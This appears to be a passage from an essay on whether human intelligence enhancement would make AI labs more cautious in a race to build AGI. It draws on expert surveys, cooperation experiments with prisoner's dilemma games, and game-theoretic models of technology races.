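A longer discussion had more effect on newcomers. In March 2026 Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event lasted about an hour and included counterarguments. Of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates of the risk and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs.

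Soares was the speaker and co-wrote the study, and the audience had chosen to come. Their median estimate was already around 50% before he spoke. People who knew a lot about the subject started with much the same estimates as people who knew little. The event therefore shows that newcomers can change their minds after an hour of argument, but not that they become more accurate. A good speaker on the other side might have moved them in the opposite direction.

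If most able people are unconcerned because they haven't looked at the arguments about AI risk, enhancement alone would change little. Enhanced people could understand the arguments faster, but a brilliant chemist can know as little about instrumental convergence as an average one. Enhanced people would become more concerned only as they heard about the subject through school, friends or the news. Society could get much of the same benefit now by explaining the danger to today's able people. Enhancement would then be less necessary for slowing the race, though it might still help once the warnings had spread.

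### People who have looked and disagree

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions) to discuss risks to humanity and compete for accuracy prizes. The organisers hoped for a consensus, but the participants didn't reach one, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, according to the Longterm Wiki.

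This is some evidence against the claim that good reasoners see the danger. Superforecasters also tend to be intelligent, scoring higher than about 80% of the population on intelligence tests (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015, *Superforecasting*). But that corresponds to an IQ of only about 113, so the result is weak evidence about people with IQs above 145.

The superforecasters then did badly at forecasting AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four outcomes that occurred, three of which were scores on standard tests for language models.

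| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the superforecasters gave low extinction risks because they expected slow progress, their estimates now deserve less weight. But they were about as accurate as the experts across all 38 questions settled by then, which ranged from climate technology to nuclear weapons. Participants who predicted these outcomes well were no more or less worried about extinction than those who predicted them badly, so we can't use short-term accuracy to decide whom to believe about AGI.

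Superforecasters have since come to expect AI to matter more. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a later panel how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap between them fell by about half. This suggests that good forecasters respond to evidence of progress they can observe, but Benson-Tilsen's argument requires people to see the danger before an AGI demonstrates it.

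The disagreement may also be about what kind of thing an AGI would be. Field found that experts tended to fall into two groups. Some saw AI as a tool that people could control and switch off, while others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own.

If theory alone can settle this question, much more intelligent people should gradually come to agree, possibly before anyone builds AGI. If only experience can settle it, they would remain divided and produce better arguments on both sides. Benson-Tilsen's "Proof by Intimidation", which needs the smartest people to agree, would then fail.

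### Loyalty and self-interest

Some intelligent people may study the arguments and reach the conclusion that suits them. Research on climate change suggests that intelligence doesn't prevent this. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (Kahan et al., 2012) tested 1,540 American adults on scientific knowledge and mathematical reasoning, and asked them how serious a risk climate change posed. People with high scores were slightly less worried on average, and much more divided. As scores rose, concern fell among people who valued hierarchy and individual freedom, and rose slightly among people who valued equality and community.

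Kahan and colleagues argue that this can be rational for each person. One voter's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate, but a voter who disagrees with their friends about it can lose them. Someone who reasons well can find better grounds for agreeing with their friends. The result is a coordination failure, because everyone would be safer if people used their reasoning to find out what is true.

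An engineer at an AI company is in a similar position. Engineers who doubt their company's work may lose friends or a promotion, while one person's doubts will hardly change when AGI arrives. Field notes that online arguments about AI have already begun to turn tribal, with insults such as "doomer". If concern about AGI came to signal loyalty to one political party, enhancing intelligence might drive the parties further apart. The division over AGI is currently less settled than the one over climate change, so the comparison may exaggerate the problem.

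Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013), in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, reviewed research on how people judge evidence that bears on their own opinions and interests. In one experiment, American students were more willing to ban a German car that was unusually dangerous to people in other vehicles from American roads than to ban an equally dangerous American car from German roads. The more intelligent students were about as biased as the others. Across studies of this kind, intelligence was only weakly related to how one-sidedly people reasoned.

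Stanovich's results suggest that enhanced people would be about as biased as people are now, and Kahan's suggest that they might also become more polarised. But neither line of research tested people anywhere near as intelligent as those Benson-Tilsen has in mind. A random sample of 1,540 adults would include only about two people with IQs above 145.

There is some evidence of a similar bias in AI companies. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. Self-interest could explain this, but people who aren't worried may also be more willing to take such jobs, or researchers in firms may know something that others don't.

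Self-interest doesn't blind everyone who works in AI to its danger. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to *Will AI kill us all* (2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% without giving a period. These three aren't a representative sample. Some founders of AI laboratories also saw a danger but still chose to build AI.

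If self-interest is the main reason people aren't more concerned about AGI, enhanced people's views would depend on their employers and friends, much as people's views do now. Those in AI companies would defend their work more skilfully, which could make them harder to persuade or regulate. Changing what society pays for would then do more to slow the race than raising anyone's IQ. Benson-Tilsen hopes that smarter people would make that change, but they would first have to overcome the same bias.

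### If low concern is correct

Smart people may also be unconcerned because the danger is small. In that case, smarter people would be right not to slow down, and a campaign that persuaded them otherwise would delay useful technology for little benefit.

There is a serious possibility that AI poses less danger by itself than some people fear. In Field's survey, 37% of experts expected future AI systems to remain tools without goals of their own. At the Harvard event, Kestin and Soares discussed the argument that language models may be easier to align than older AI because they learn from human writing and so may understand what people want. The researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues worried much more about what people would do with AI than about what AI would do by itself. If they are right, greater intelligence might help most by making people better at dealing with fraud, misinformation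 and unemployment.

The number of experts who are worried or unconcerned doesn't settle whether AGI is dangerous. Some unconcerned experts may not have examined the question, and others may have reasons not to. People who already fear AGI are more likely to become safety researchers, and they then spend their careers among others who agree with them. Enhancement would be most valuable if it helped both groups find their own mistakes, whichever group turned out to be right.

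Low concern can also mean different things. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% thinks it is unlikely, but 5% is still high for a risk of extinction. In Field's survey, 77% of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought people generally overstated those risks.

Even if 5% were exactly right, it would not by itself justify racing. If laboratories A and B both hurried at that level of risk, each would get 0.45 on average, instead of 3 if both took care.

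## Whether more intelligent people cooperate better

Two laboratories can agree that AGI is dangerous and still both hurry, because neither trusts the other to hold back. Smarter people would therefore do more to slow the race if they were also better at cooperating. Economists have studied whether they are by paying people to play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating corresponds to taking care and defecting corresponds to hurrying.

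Most of the evidence comes from repeated games, in which the same two people play several rounds and can react to what the other did before. Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, collected 36 such experiments run at universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for each additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. But selective universities differ from others in many ways besides their students' intelligence, and any of these differences might explain the result.

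*Average Player Traits as Predictors of Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel, 2014) avoided part of this problem by testing the players themselves. Pairs with a higher average score on Raven's test, in which people complete visual patterns, cooperated more over ten rounds.

### Sorting players by intelligence

In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) gave 130 students Raven's test and invited them back two days later. They put the higher scorers in one set of sessions and the lower scorers in another, without telling anyone why. The students then played for these payoffs (the player's own payoff listed first).

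| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 48, 48 | 12, 50 |
| **Player defects** | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

After each round, there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner, so a game lasted four rounds on average. When a game ended, everyone started another with a new partner.

Both groups cooperated about equally often in the first few games. After that, the higher scorers learned to cooperate 80 to 90% of the time, while the lower scorers stayed at about 40%. The higher scorers were probably not just nicer people, since the groups started out alike and had similar personalities according to a questionnaire.

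Much of the gap came from what players did after a round in which both had cooperated. Lower scorers were more likely to defect in the next round, which gained them 2 units but often led their partner to stop cooperating. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people fail to apply a rule they know and can state.

Small differences in how often people defect by mistake can have large effects. If each player does so 2% of the time, a pair has an 85% chance of getting through four rounds without a mistake. At 10%, the chance falls to 43%.

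Intelligence made almost no difference in a repeated stag hunt, the game that laboratories A and B play when both see the danger of hurrying. Both groups of students soon cooperated and kept doing so. If everyone in charge already saw the danger, people of ordinary intelligence might cooperate well enough. Greater intelligence would help more while the laboratories still expected to gain by hurrying.

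The researchers also sorted other students by personality. Agreeable groups were about 10% more cooperative at first, but the difference mostly disappeared with experience. Conscientious groups cooperated less, apparently because cautious people didn't want to risk being cheated. This slightly weakens Persson and Savulescu's case that making people more altruistic would make them safer, although they had much larger changes in mind.

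### When cooperation pays

A simple strategy shows why the future matters. Each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Let a be the payoff when both cooperate, b the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, d the payoff when both defect, and δ the chance of another round.

A player who always cooperates with such a partner can expect

a + δa + δ²a + … = a ÷ (1 − δ)

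A player who defects gets b once and d in every later round, for a total of

b + δd ÷ (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good if

δ ≥ (b − a) ÷ (b − d)

With the payoffs in the experiment, this is (50 − 48) ÷ (50 − 25), or 0.08. Players who trust each other to follow the strategy should cooperate even if there is only an 8% chance of another round. For laboratories A and B, with their original payoffs of 3, 4 and 1, the chance has to be at least one third. In a game with only one round, δ is zero and defecting always gives a higher payoff.

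But Proto and colleagues found that meeting this condition isn't enough to make people cooperate. They had another 110 students play with a 50% chance of another round, far above the required 8%. Cooperation stayed low in both groups, except in one session of higher scorers.

The condition assumes that the partner will cooperate too. If the partner might always defect, a player who cooperates in the first round risks getting 12 instead of 25. A player choosing between the never-forgive strategy and always defecting should choose the first only if enough of the other players are also willing to cooperate. The required share is about 16% when the chance of another round is 75%, and 38% when the chance is 50%.

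The researchers estimated that by the last five of the shorter games, about 40% of the higher scorers and 23% of the lower scorers were using strategies that answered cooperation with cooperation. Always defecting was therefore sensible for the lower scorers and about as good as cooperating for the higher scorers.

In the longer games, 53% of the lower scorers used cooperative strategies of this kind. With that many cooperators, the 44% who always defected earned about 29 units a round when they could have earned 36 by cooperating. Only 4% of the higher scorers always defected. Greater intelligence seems to have helped people find the strategy that earned the most, which was to cooperate only when the relationship was likely to last.

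The same calculation can be done for A and B. Suppose that B either follows the never-forgive strategy or always hurries. A should start by taking care only if the probability that B will reciprocate is greater than

(1 − δ) ÷ 2δ

| Chance of another round | Average number of rounds | How likely B must be to reciprocate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | A should hurry even if B is certain to reciprocate |
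| 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 75% | 4 | 17% |
| 90% | 10 | 6% |

These figures leave out the danger of hurrying, and including it would make taking care more attractive. They show that a long relationship can make up for a lack of trust, even between directors who see no danger.

### When some players are smarter than others

Enhancement would probably reach some people before others, so it also matters how people of different ability cooperate with each other. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (*Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, 2022) repeated the longer game with 214 students in Heidelberg. They grouped about half the students by test score, as before, and put the rest in mixed sessions.

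People cooperated more on average in the mixed sessions than in the sorted ones. In the first 20 games, lower scorers playing among themselves cooperated about 22% less often than people in mixed sessions, while higher scorers among themselves cooperated about 10% more often. Lower scorers learned to cooperate faster and earned more when they played with higher scorers. Higher scorers did slightly worse in mixed sessions than they would have among themselves.

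They also became harsher in mixed sessions, where they were less likely to cooperate again after a partner had defected. The researchers explain this with a model in which players sometimes make mistakes in carrying out their strategies. In the model, forgiving a partner is worthwhile if the partner will then cooperate reliably, but less so if the partner keeps making mistakes. As mistakes become more common, players shift towards harsher strategies, and with enough mistakes, everyone ends up always defecting. In the experiment, people with higher scores made fewer mistakes, and everyone made fewer with practice.

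This is encouraging for partial enhancement, because a few reliable cooperators could teach others to cooperate. But the students didn't know one another's scores, whereas people would often know who had been enhanced.

Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) tested how information about their own and their partner's intelligence affects people's cooperation in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. They recruited 430 students, of whom 100 played the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs and a 75% chance of another round. Some saw their own Raven score and a narrow range that included their partner's, while others saw neither. Seeing this information reduced cooperation in the first round of each game by about 12 percentage points.

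The reduction was larger when the two scores were further apart. The change was clearest among players who knew they had the higher score, apparently because they didn't trust their partners to see the value of cooperating. Their partners changed less, and lost about 2.3 units in an average first round because the higher scorers cheated them more often.

The other students played a game called the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Two governments are in a similar position if both want a treaty but each wants the other to make more of the concessions. In one version, coordinating gave one player 48 and the other 25, while failing to coordinate gave both nothing. When players knew the test scores, higher scorers insisted on their preferred outcome more often, and pairs coordinated about 5 percentage points less often. Insisting led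 to more failures, so the higher scorers didn't get their way more often.

In another version, the less favoured player got only 12, and knowing the scores had no clear effect on how often pairs coordinated. Lower scorers were less willing to give in, and higher scorers stopped trying to make them. People with less ability may therefore stand up for themselves when enough is at stake, which matters for any negotiation between enhanced and unenhanced officials.

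Lambrecht and colleagues never paired people with equal scores, so we can learn little from their results about two negotiators who know they are equally brilliant. If everyone gained the same number of IQ points, the differences between people would stay the same, so this experiment would give no reason to expect less trust. If one country enhanced its officials and its rival didn't, the larger gap in intelligence might make an agreement harder to reach.

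### Games with no future

In a single anonymous round of the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player has no reason to cooperate, yet roughly half of people do. Smarter people may be more likely to notice that they have nothing to lose by defecting. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* suggests that people evolved to behave as if others were watching, and that more intelligent people more easily grasp that an anonymous experiment is different.

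Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2014), in *In Search of Homo economicus*, looked for people who behave like the selfish, rational person of economics textbooks. They had 446 residents of fairly wealthy Tokyo suburbs play several games, including one where a player decides how much money to share with a stranger. Thirty-one people (7%) always kept everything for themselves. This group had high IQs and tended to think carefully before deciding.

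But the blogger Neuroskeptic (2014), in *Spotted at last*, pointed out that the selfish group's average IQ was only about 107, roughly 10 points above the others'. Their scores also overlapped with everyone else's, so most people with an IQ of 107 aren't consistently selfish. Another 39 people were almost as selfish, but acted on impulse. Enhancement might make people like these more careful without making them kinder.

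According to PsyPost, Yamagishi and his colleagues also found that the calculating group used longer-term strategies than other participants. That fits the results from repeated games, since someone who defects in a single round out of self-interest might cooperate for the same reason if the game continued.

But intelligent people don't always behave selfishly when they won't interact again. Stephen Burks and colleagues had people play a one-round game in which the first player sends money to the second, who can send some back. According to Proto and colleagues, people with higher IQs sent more as first movers, although a purely selfish partner would have returned nothing. As second movers, they returned more to people who had trusted them and less to people who hadn't.

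In the ten-round games that Al-Ubaydli and colleagues studied, pairs with higher test scores cooperated more, although in theory neither player should cooperate at all when both know which round is last. Both should defect in the tenth round, because nothing comes after it. They can then gain nothing by cooperating in the ninth, and so on back to the first. The players who cooperated evidently didn't reason all the way back, or didn't expect their partners to.

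Much smarter people might cooperate less. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot of money or pass and let it grow. Both can do well by passing for a while, but reasoning backward from the last move implies that the first player should take the money immediately. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij found that people who are good at this kind of reasoning tend to take the money sooner. Lambrecht and colleagues note that ordinary participants also took it sooner when their opponents were professional chess players. Expecting an opponent to reason perfectly can therefore be enough to make people stop cooperating.

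### Which game the AGI race resembles

AI companies and governments repeat much of what they do. Companies release one model after another and compete for the same researchers every year, while governments negotiate, inspect and renegotiate. A laboratory that breaks a promise about testing its next model can expect its rivals to break theirs. In repeated interactions like these, smarter directors should be better at seeing what they would lose by hurrying.

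Cooperation could be harder to sustain in the final stage, because rivals might never be able to retaliate against a laboratory that gained a decisive lead. The formal model of the race treats it as a single contest of this kind. Suppose A and B expect a 90% chance of another round this year, but only a 25% chance once either is close to AGI. A needs very little trust in B for taking care to be in A's interest this year, but in the later stage it would not be in A's interest however much A trusted B.

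Very intelligent directors would foresee this, and if they know that cooperation will collapse next year, they have less reason to cooperate this year. The results from ten-round games suggest that somewhat smarter people would cooperate anyway, while the results with chess players suggest that people known to be brilliant might not. Uncertainty about when the last stage begins would help, because nobody could then reason backwards from it. An enforceable treaty would also help, because it would penalize hurrying immediately, whether or not there was another round.

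Repetition also helps only if laboratories can tell what their rivals have done. In the experiments, players saw their partner's choice after every round. A laboratory can see that a rival has released a model, but not necessarily whether the rival skipped a safety test or trained a more powerful model in secret. Suppose B will cooperate until it catches A hurrying. With the payoffs used here, A should take care if its chance of being caught in each round is at least (1 − δ) ÷ 2δ, the same formula as for trust. Inspectors would have to catch one in six violations if the chance of another round is 75%, and half of them if it is 50%.

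Inspectors can also accuse an honest laboratory by mistake, and a rival who never forgave would then end cooperation over the error. Proto and colleagues cite an experiment by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues in which the experimenters sometimes changed players' choices at random. Players became more lenient and forgiving, possibly because they knew that the mistakes weren't their partners' fault. Smarter negotiators might write such leniency into a treaty, for example by requiring a second inspection before anyone retaliates, but this would also give a dishonest laboratory more time to cheat.

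More competitors would make cooperation more fragile. The experiments involved two players at a time, whereas a race might involve ten laboratories. If each laboratory hurries by mistake in 2% of rounds, and one mistake makes all the others hurry, the chance that cooperation lasts four rounds falls from 85% with two laboratories to 45% with ten. Halving the rate of mistakes would raise the chance with ten to 67%. Greater reliability would therefore be especially valuable in a large group, provided that enhancement reached every laboratory. Penalizing only the offender would also help, because the other laboratories wouldn't all have to hurry in response.

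The stakes in a race to AGI would also be much higher. In the experiment by Proto and colleagues, a player gained 0.8 pence by defecting against a cooperator, and the average participant went home with about £20. Students might learn to resist such a small temptation and still give in if billions of dollars or national security depended on the outcome. They could also learn from dozens of short games with new partners, while an AI laboratory might get no second chance after one serious betrayal.

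These experiments all compared people who already differed in intelligence, rather than raising anyone's. In Heidelberg, the higher scorers had IQs of about 102 to 127, and someone who gained 40 points could end up well above that range. At that level, making fewer mistakes would probably still help cooperation, but better backward reasoning might harm it.

Companies and states may also behave differently from individuals. A director who has learned to trust a rival can be replaced, or overruled by investors who want an earlier release. Enhanced people would presumably also cooperate better within their own company, which could help it build AGI sooner without increasing trust between rivals.

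## What a model of the race predicts when competitors get smarter

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race as a single contest, with no later round in which to punish cheating. The paper doesn't discuss enhancement, but its formulas predict what would happen if the competitors became smarter.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, regardless of the losers' precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

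A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins when enmity is 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when it is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own.

### Rivals, enmity and information

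Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by about ε ÷ μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. But if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n when there are n teams, it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

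or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More rivals and more enmity both lower safety. A higher μ raises it, because skill then counts for more and cutting corners for less.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
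|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is just behind the leader can guarantee a win by cutting corners on safety, while a team that knows nothing about its position only slightly improves its chances by doing so. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too.

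There are exceptions. When μ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than to know only its own. Adding teams can also lower the risk slightly if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

Enhancement could therefore add to the danger by producing more competent teams, or by making each team better at judging its rivals.

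### Two laboratories that know each other's strength

The case with known capabilities is easy to work out for two laboratories. Suppose A is ahead of B by D and chooses safety s. If B lets A win, B can expect (1 − e)s. To win instead, B has to choose a safety level just below s − D, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − D. B therefore holds back if

(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, which means s ≤ D ÷ e

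A wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of D ÷ e or 1, whichever is smaller. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, A's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. On average, A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.2. Both would do better if A took every precaution and B let it win, since A would get 1 and B would get 0.5. But B could then win with a safety level of 0.79, and A would have to drop to 0.98 to get back in front. They would keep undercutting each other on safety until A reached 0.4.

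The model also has other stable outcomes, and this is the best of them. For example, if B expected to lose and set its safety at 0.1, A could set its safety no higher than 0.3 and still win. Neither could then gain by changing its choice alone.

### Making the laboratories smarter

Armstrong and colleagues don't apply their formula to enhancement, but doing so is simple. The effect depends on who becomes smarter and whether they also become less hostile.

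| Effect of enhancement | Lead | Enmity | A's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Both gain the same amount of capability | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A's lead doubles | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| A's lead halves | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Enmity halves | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |

If smarter staff added the same amount to both laboratories' capabilities, nothing would change. If they doubled both capabilities, the lead would double too, and the race would become safer. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, since the model's units don't correspond to IQ points or years of research.

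Enhancement might also reduce how much precautions slow laboratories down. If each unit of safety slowed a laboratory down by only half as much, A could maintain a safety level of 0.8, just as if its lead had doubled. But if a third laboratory used enhancement to come within 0.1 of A, A's safety would fall to 0.2, because it depends on A's lead over its closest rival.

The model doesn't include time, so it can't show when anyone would build AGI. A change that doubled A's lead might make the race much safer and also bring AGI years earlier.

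### Seeing more of the danger

So far both laboratories know exactly how dangerous it is to cut corners. If smarter people recognise more of the danger, as Benson-Tilsen expects, the model can be extended to include this. Suppose the laboratories perceive only a fraction d of the true risk. They then believe that an AI built with safety s has a chance of 1 − d(1 − s) of working as intended. B holds back if

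(1 − e) × (1 − d(1 − s)) ≥ 1 − d(1 − s + D)

and the highest safety level A can choose without losing is

s = D ÷ e − (1 − d) ÷ d

However, A never has to cut its precautions below D, because at that point B could only draw level even if it took none. The results below use the same lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5.

| Share of the true danger perceived | A's safety |
|---|---|
| 83% or less | 0.20 |
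| 90% | 0.29 |
| 95% | 0.35 |
| 100% | 0.40 |

Recognizing 80% of the danger instead of half would make no difference here. Even full recognition leaves a 60% chance of disaster, because correcting the laboratories' mistake about the risk does not fix their coordination failure. B's view of the danger is also the one that matters. If A's staff saw all of it and B's saw only 90%, A would still have to settle for 0.29 or lose the race.

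People may also underestimate how bad a disaster would be, and correcting that mistake does more. Enmity in the model is really a ratio:

e = (value of winning − value of losing to a safe rival) ÷ (value of winning − value of a disaster)

Suppose a lab values winning at 10, losing at 5 and a disaster at 0, so that e is 0.5. If its directors realise that the disaster would kill them and everyone they know, and lower its value to −10, e falls to 0.25 and A's safety rises to 0.8. At −15, A can take every precaution. Smarter people would therefore make this race much safer if they came to see disaster as far worse than losing, not just as more likely than they had thought.

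An experiment with human players gives some reason to doubt that knowing the odds is enough to make people choose safety. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players facing a 90% maximum chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%, and players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

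They responded more to their rival. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after the other player had done so, and being behind tended to make them less careful. The researchers hadn't planned these analyses, and the evidence for the effect of being behind was weaker. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AGI disaster would hit everyone.

### Luck, desperate followers and extra brainpower

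In the original model, a team with even a tiny advantage is certain to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a small lead only somewhat improves a team's chance of winning. This usually makes the race safer, because cutting corners on safety is less likely to win it.

The effect of information also depends on how much a small lead matters. Competitors who learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut their precautions drastically. Unless small leads are nearly decisive, the relaxing effect is stronger, and it is safer for everyone to know all the capabilities than for each competitor to know only its own. If luck plays a large part in building AGI, better analysts could therefore reduce the danger by helping competitors learn about each other's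 capabilities.

An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also let the losers' AI cause disasters. That makes the race more dangerous, because losers tend to be the ones who cut corners on safety, and because each competitor can rely on the others to be careful. Smarter staff at the leading laboratory would then help less than the original model implies.

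*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) drops the assumption that competitors decide only once. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time and decide in each period whether to wait or use it. A state runs a smaller risk of disaster if it understands more than the version it is using requires. A state that fully masters the technology can no longer cause a disaster.

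They find that a larger lead isn't always safer. A state that is far behind gives up, but one that is moderately behind, and hostile enough, may use its best technology before understanding it, because that is its only real chance of winning. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely and may become more careful. Enhancing the weaker side could therefore make the race more dangerous at first and safer later. In the original model, by contrast, every reduction in the lead makes the race more dangerous until the two sides are level.

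Safety research can also backfire in their model. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always use their most powerful technology if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20%, both wait at first, and they use a less powerful version if they draw level. Researchers who cut the risk per attempt from just above 20% to just below 17% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. They would have to cut it much further to make one less likely. Partial success in alignment could restart a race between A and B in the same way. More hostility never reduces the danger in this model, so lower enmity is the most dependable benefit that enhancement could bring.

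*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents the model that bears most directly on timing. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. If enhancement is like giving every firm more resources, it always brings AGI sooner in this model.

The effect of extra resources on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. It reverses at a critical number, above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Splitting the same resources among more firms makes the race both faster and more dangerous. But comparing intelligence to resources leaves out any effect intelligence might have on what people want or understand.

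### Refusing to race

In the original model, somebody always builds the AI. A laboratory can take more precautions, but it can't decide that the project is too dangerous and persuade its rival to stop too. Later models differ on whether fear of disaster could lead laboratories to stop.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if a disaster would hurt every competitor equally, its size doesn't affect whether a competitor deploys now or waits. The same loss appears on both sides of that comparison, so it cancels out. If this is right, smarter people could understand the danger perfectly and race exactly as before.

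The argument holds only if a competitor's own restraint does not make a disaster less likely. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that restraint does reduce the risk. In their model, two states each choose between racing to superintelligence, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, and pausing to make it completely safe. They measure the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe win, so a harm of 2 means the catastrophe would be twice as bad as the win would be good.

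The model's formulas give two thresholds for a pair of equally capable states. Below the first, both race. Between the thresholds, each state races or pauses according to which it expects the other to do. Above the second, both pause regardless of what they expect.

| Conditions | Cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable | Cost at which each pauses regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, outcome fairly predictable | 1.6 | 8.9 |
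| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, outcome fairly predictable | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, outcome less predictable | 0.8 | 2.2 |

If enhancement led both governments to raise their estimate of the cost from 1 to 3, a pause would become possible in the first row and certain in the third. This effect is much larger than that of recognising the full probability of disaster in the earlier example. But a pause would still depend on trust in the first two rows, and in the second it was already possible at a cost of 1. When the states aren't equally capable, the leader may also pause while the other state races to overtake it.

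Roussel and colleagues make the more convincing assumption for AGI, because a laboratory that skips its own tests presumably adds to the danger. But in their model, one state still goes on to win even if both pause, so the model shows when states would be careful rather than when they would give up superintelligence.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms can stop for good and keep the profits from what they have already built. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, they stop by a definite point, which comes earlier the faster the risk grows. But if each is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may continue until a disaster happens. They may also do so if each suspects that the other would never stop, and if this suspicion is strong enough, disaster is the only possible outcome.

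Enhancement would help in this model if it made firms more confident that their rivals' directors could follow the reasoning. In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if every competitor did. That fits a race in which firms are concerned but don't trust each other, although such statements are easy to make.

### Agreements, inspection and repeated choices

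Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might agree to move away from the equilibrium, but they don't model such an agreement. In the two-laboratory example, if B made a binding promise to accept defeat, A's safety would rise from 0.4 to 1 and B's expected payoff from 0.2 to 0.5. A treaty that B's directors believed in would do more for safety than giving them a full understanding of the risk. But A would have to know whether B was keeping its promise, and the model doesn't include any way to check.

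*Racing to Ruin* shows that faster detection makes stopping safer, because a rival can respond quickly, but also means that a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. At moderate levels of trust, a small improvement in monitoring can therefore make firms less willing to stop, while a larger one makes them willing again. If smarter engineers designed better inspections, a slight improvement might not be enough to make firms more willing to stop.

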